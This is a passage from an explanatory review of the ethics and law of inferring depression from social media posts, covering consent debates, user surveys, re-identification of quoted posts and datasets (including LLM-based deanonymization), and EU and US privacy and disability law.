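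In several of the papers, researchers argued that asking account holders to take part could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues traced this argument from 2015 to 2022 and found that researchers had repeated it without justifying it. Consent normally protects people against coercion because it lets them refuse. An unexpected message from a stranger who suspects they are depressed could upset someone, but a researcher can ask for consent before making a prediction, or without revealing one.

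### Are public posts free to use?

Some argue that researchers may use public posts without asking the people who wrote them. *What can we learn about the psychiatric diagnostic categories*, a 2022 study that applied machine learning to patients' accounts of their illnesses, argues that people who post on an open forum consent implicitly because they understand that anyone can read and analyse their words. Its researchers recorded no usernames and automatically removed every word that did not describe symptoms. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, a review of 47 reports, found that some commentators regard posters as authors of published material rather than participants in a study. Others in the review pointed out that researchers cannot realistically ask very large numbers of people for consent.

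A strict consent rule could also block beneficial research. Benton and colleagues note that more than 40,000 Americans die by suicide each year and that too little research leads to more deaths. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* argues that because companies already sell software that monitors people's mental health, researchers should study its likely biases now, even with imperfect data. A study of racial bias has to know or guess people's race, which adds a second sensitive inference to the one about their mental health.

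The argument that posting publicly implies consent is weakest in its assumption that posters know how their posts may be used. Many people understand that strangers can read their posts, but far fewer expect a program to combine thousands of them into a medical prediction. Someone who tweets about being awake at four in the morning has told readers about one bad night. A program that computes a depression score from 3,000 such tweets infers something the person never stated, and their willingness to have the tweets read does not imply consent to that assessment.

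People also post with a particular audience in mind. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) describes a British study that used posts from the Reddit forum r/schizophrenia to examine the experience of being diagnosed with schizophrenia. The researchers had ethical approval and anonymised the data, but they had not contacted the forum's moderators, who were required to approve all research. After members objected, the team apologised and retracted the paper in December 2024. The moderators then created a tag that let users opt out of research, but removed it because nobody used it. Perhaps members trusted the moderators to screen requests, or few noticed the tag.

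Asking for consent is impractical for a random sample of 48,000 people, but not for every study. Eichstaedt and colleagues asked emergency patients for consent, and about a quarter agreed. Those who did not may differ in important ways from those who did, so asking for consent creates its own selection bias. But it also lets researchers collect independent evidence of who is ill, which public posts cannot provide. The studies that checked posts against medical records, questionnaires and clinical diagnoses all relied on people who had agreed to take part.

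*A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) treats consent as part of a wider set of ethical tensions, which it groups into three areas: the gap between ethics committees and social media research, the validity of the data and models, and the consequences for the people affected. Accuracy is therefore an ethical matter too, because a person who agrees to an assessment is still wronged if a badly validated model labels them depressed.

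Benton and colleagues offer practical rules for researchers who go ahead, and several of them address inferred labels directly:

- Obtain consent where possible. Otherwise, publish a statement of what data the team holds and why, and let people opt out by giving their account name.
- Store inferred labels apart from the posts, connect the two only through an anonymous identifier, and restrict who can open either file.
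- Leave names and profile pictures out of publications, and paraphrase sensitive posts or invent examples.
- Share data only with researchers who accept the same safeguards.
- Be wary of linking a person's accounts on different sites, since someone may use a public Twitter profile and a separate, less identifiable account on a health forum.

These rules are voluntary, and the opt-out, like the one Samaritans Radar offered, helps only people who already know about the project. Few papers show that teams follow the storage rule. Ajmani and colleagues found that 9% described how they stored their data.

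### What users say

Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, asked social media users in the UK about a proposed program that would analyse Facebook posts for signs of depression so that charities could advertise their services to people who might need them. Of the people who answered, 60.0% supported the idea (96 of 160), 43.9% would consent to analysis of their own posts (69 of 157), and 15.3% would be comfortable if it happened without their explicit consent (24 of 157).

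Support also depended on an assumption, because the question asked people to suppose that the technique "is shown to work well", which no study has yet established for everyday posts. Only 22.7% of respondents thought that a recent low mood would be evident from their public activity, and of 44 people asked how they behave when very low, 33 said that they post less than usual. On Facebook, 75% shared their state of mind only with friends, while 11.5% did so publicly.

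The 183 respondents do not represent the British public. Charities helped to recruit them, and 62% had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think about seeking help. The survey ran from February to October 2018. During that time, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, which may have hardened opinions. The British Psychological Society also notes in its account of the survey a worry about over-diagnosis and the stigma of being falsely identified as distressed.

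People are more comfortable with statistics on whole populations. For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (2016), Mikal, Hurst and Conway held five focus groups with 26 Twitter users in the western United States, 16 of whom reported a depression diagnosis. Opinions ranged from enthusiasm to opposition, but participants were broadly positive as long as researchers published only aggregated results. Many thought that using a public site, or leaving an account public, implied consent to analysis.

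Some participants in the same discussions knew little about what they were consenting to. One was unconcerned about old tweets because Twitter "won't let you scroll back that far", although anyone could retrieve them through the company's data service. Others felt safe because they had few followers. Mikal and colleagues conclude that some people who say they expect no privacy in fact expect some, because they misunderstand how long posts last, how widely they spread and what software can do with them. The participants were mostly young men, recruited largely through Reddit.

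Other studies find that people want to be asked. According to *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, a survey of Twitter users by Fiesler and Proferes found that few knew researchers could use their tweets, and that most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers depended heavily on who was doing the research and why. In *#BeSeen*, a British study of self-harm images, most of the young people interviewed were positive about researchers using their posts, but stressed that researchers should ask for consent. One said, "They need to ask first. If they ask, I wouldn't mind."

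Young people can also hold conflicting views about the same technology. *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think the industry should take* includes a survey of 43 young people, of whom 29 (67%) agreed that companies should use AI to identify users at risk of suicide or self-harm. But 16 (37%) agreed with a statement that rejected this kind of detection and intervention altogether as unethical, so at least two people must have agreed with both.

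Experience of illness also seems to affect attitudes. Harrigian and Dredze cite research in which psychiatric patients approved more strongly of social media analysis than the general public did. A survey of one group would therefore be a poor guide to the other's views.

### Finding the person behind a post

Researchers often remove usernames and describe the result as anonymous, but a verbatim quotation can still identify the person who wrote it. A reader can paste the quotation into a search engine or the platform's own search box, find the original post, and open the account that published it. The profile or other posts may then reveal a name, a town or an employer.

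Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, tested whether quoted tweets could be traced to the people who posted them, using articles listed in the medical database PubMed in 2015 and 2016 that analysed the content of tweets. Of these articles, 72% quoted at least one tweet, and searching for the quoted words led to the person who posted it 84% of the time. If that rate applies to each article, about six in ten quoted a tweet that could be traced this way. In addition, 21% of the articles printed a username, which made a search unnecessary. Only one article reported obtaining consent for what it disclosed.

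Researchers have continued to quote posts verbatim. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, a 2024 review of 108 health care studies, found 52 that used only verbatim quotes. Of these, 17 reported trying to hide users' identities, generally by removing names and personal details, which does not stop someone from searching for the quoted words.

Paraphrasing a quotation does not always hide its source. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (2022) tested 22 research reports and located sources for all three that quoted verbatim and for 11 of the 19 that had reworded their quotations. Contextual details can also identify people. In the 1990s, one critic faulted a study of an online sexual abuse forum for hiding members' names while printing the forum's name and the date and time of each post. Writing style and patterns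 of connections can identify people too. In one test, two computer scientists used an anonymized map of who followed whom on Twitter to re-identify a third of the users who also had an account on the photo site Flickr, with an error rate of 12%.

Whole data sets can also be re-identified. The CLPsych organisers had replaced account names with anonymous identifiers, removed web addresses and most other metadata, and erased the list connecting each identifier to its account. Harrigian and Dredze needed to know which record belonged to which account so that they could collect newer tweets, and the organisers gave them permission and the original list of account names. The researchers downloaded recent tweets from each account, added others from their university's archive, and looked for accounts and records with the same posting times. They then confirmed each match by comparing the text.

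The matching relinked nearly all of the depression group but only a fifth of the controls. The researchers could not fully explain this gap, but it may come from how the organisers had archived the data. The researchers kept the account names only as long as they needed them for the matching. An outsider would not have had the list of names, so the task would be harder, but the timestamps and text were enough to rebuild a connection that the organisers had deliberately destroyed.

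Benton and colleagues suggest sharing numerical features or coded tokens instead of sensitive posts. This protects people better, but other teams cannot use pre-trained word embeddings with it, and current LLMs, which read ordinary text, could not use such data at all. Deleting a post from the platform also does not remove it from copies that researchers have already downloaded.

Language models make re-identification easier because they can search for meaning as well as exact words. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built a system that picks out clues to identity from one set of posts, finds similar profiles in another set and then reasons about which candidates match. In its best results, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without an LLM found almost none. One test linked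 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles for people who had connected the two themselves, with the connection hidden from the system. People who don't publicly link their accounts may be harder to identify.

LLMs can also draw many conclusions about one person from little text. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 people uploaded their ChatGPT histories, which are private conversations rather than posts. The study's system produced an average of 411 inferences per person from an average of 208 messages. Each participant rated about 12 of these inferences. Checking all of them would mean reviewing about twice as many inferences as messages.

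### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to anyone who monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, including researchers and companies based elsewhere. Article 9 forbids processing health data, including any personal data that reveal a person's mental health, unless an exception applies.

The EU Court of Justice decided in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that the legal protection of sensitive data extends to facts that someone can deduce. A Lithuanian law required certain officials to declare their private interests, and the authorities published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can usually work out a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data.

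Two later rulings make the principle easier to apply to depression classifiers. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company set out to obtain it, so a false positive gets the same protection as a correct detection. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that online orders for medicines sold without a prescription were health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else, which means that a merely probable conclusion about someone's health can be enough.

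After these rulings, a depression score attached to an identifiable person very likely falls under Article 9. The status of the posts before anyone runs a model on them remains untested. If posts count as health data whenever software could infer an illness from them, nearly every posting history would count, and platforms would need an exception just to store them. Otherwise, Article 9's protection begins only once a model has produced a score.

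One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It applies to a diagnosis that someone has tweeted about, but offers little support for inferring depression from the sad posts of someone who has not disclosed one. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. By analogy, announcing a diagnosis would not permit others to estimate how severe the illness is now, but no ruling has tested this.

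Other exceptions cover explicit consent and scientific research. The research exception requires safeguards and depends on EU or national law, so the same study may be lawful in one country and need changes in another.

The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions may use sensitive data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. So a firm that sold depression scores to employers could break the rule even if the employers made the final choice.

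In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU laws. A leaked draft would have limited the protection in Article 9 to data that directly reveal a person's health, which would have excluded most inferences. The Commission dropped this change from the published proposal, so the rulings on deduced facts would still apply. The published text would allow some sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, provided that developers try to keep such data out and, where feasible, remove what they find. It would also treat information as personal only for organisations that have reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A depression data set without usernames could then fall outside the GDPR for some organisations that use it, although LLMs that can match accounts make it harder for them to argue that they have no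 such means. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before any of this becomes law.

The EU's AI Act has limited reach over emotions inferred from written text. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes many other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. But it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which comes from physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face or voice. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission says that the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not from what they write. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the ban's own wording does not mention biometric data, so a court could still apply it to text.

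The Act can still cover text classifiers because of how they are used. Systems for selecting job applicants and for pricing life or health insurance are high-risk whatever data they process, and their developers must manage risks and test data for bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them in the same November 2025 package.

### Health privacy law in the United States

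The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American health privacy law, protects information according to who holds it. Its privacy rule binds health insurers, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and contractors working for them. A social network, advertiser or university computer science department is usually none of these, so HIPAA does not protect a depression score in its files. The same score would be protected if a hospital calculated it and put it in a patient's record.

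Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, was written partly to fill this gap. It covers data that identify a consumer's mental health, including information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by means such as machine learning. Companies need consent to collect such data, unless they need the data to provide something the consumer has asked for, and they need separate consent to share them. On its face, the Act covers a company that infers depression from a customer's private messages.

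How the Act applies to public posts is less clear. It excludes information that a company reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. The posts may meet that description, but the conclusion drawn from them was never public, and courts have yet to decide whether the exclusion covers it. California has gone further, at least in principle. In a 2022 opinion, its attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business holds about them, even if the business drew them from public sources.

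Washington's Act also excludes research in the public interest that an ethics board has approved and monitors. A study exempted from ethics review might not qualify, because the board does not monitor it. Individuals can sue under the Act, but they must show harm to their business or property, which is difficult for someone whose only injury is that a company recorded a false diagnosis. The state's attorney general can sue without having to show such harm. The first private lawsuit under the Act, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, not inferred illness.

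### Disability law and people wrongly labelled as ill

Privacy laws govern how health inferences are made, while the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) governs how employers act on them. The ADA protects people with disabilities and people whom an employer merely regards as having an impairment. Since Congress amended it in 2008, a rejected applicant need only show that the employer acted because of a perceived impairment, unless that impairment is both short-lived and minor. The applicant need not show that the employer thought it severe. An employer can therefore break the law by rejecting someone because a classifier reports depression, even if the report is wrong.

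Employers also face limits on gathering the information. They may not require a medical examination before making a job offer, and may require one of existing staff only for reasons related to the job. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality test was a medical examination because it was designed in a way that could reveal mental illness. The company had given the test, which included a scale for depression, to employees seeking promotion. A depression classifier has a more openly medical purpose than that test. But the employees had answered questions, and courts have not settled whether using software to analyze an applicant's old posts also counts as a medical examination.

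Predictions of future depression have the weakest legal protection. De Choudhury and colleagues trained their 2013 model on tweets from before the onset of depression, hoping to warn people early. An employer could use such predictions to avoid hiring people who are well but might become ill. In 2019 two federal appeals courts held that the ADA does not cover discrimination based on a possible future impairment. One case involved a massage therapist whose employer feared she would be exposed to Ebola on a trip to Ghana, and the other an obese applicant whom a railway thought likely to develop other illnesses. Under that reasoning, a person labelled "at risk of depression" may have no claim, even though a person labelled "depressed" has one.

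Anyone bringing such a case would first have to discover that a classifier had influenced the decision. American employers generally do not have to explain a rejection, and a vendor could sell a prediction of depression as a score for "resilience" or "attitude". No court has decided whether an employer that relies on such a score, without knowing what it measures, regards the applicant as impaired.
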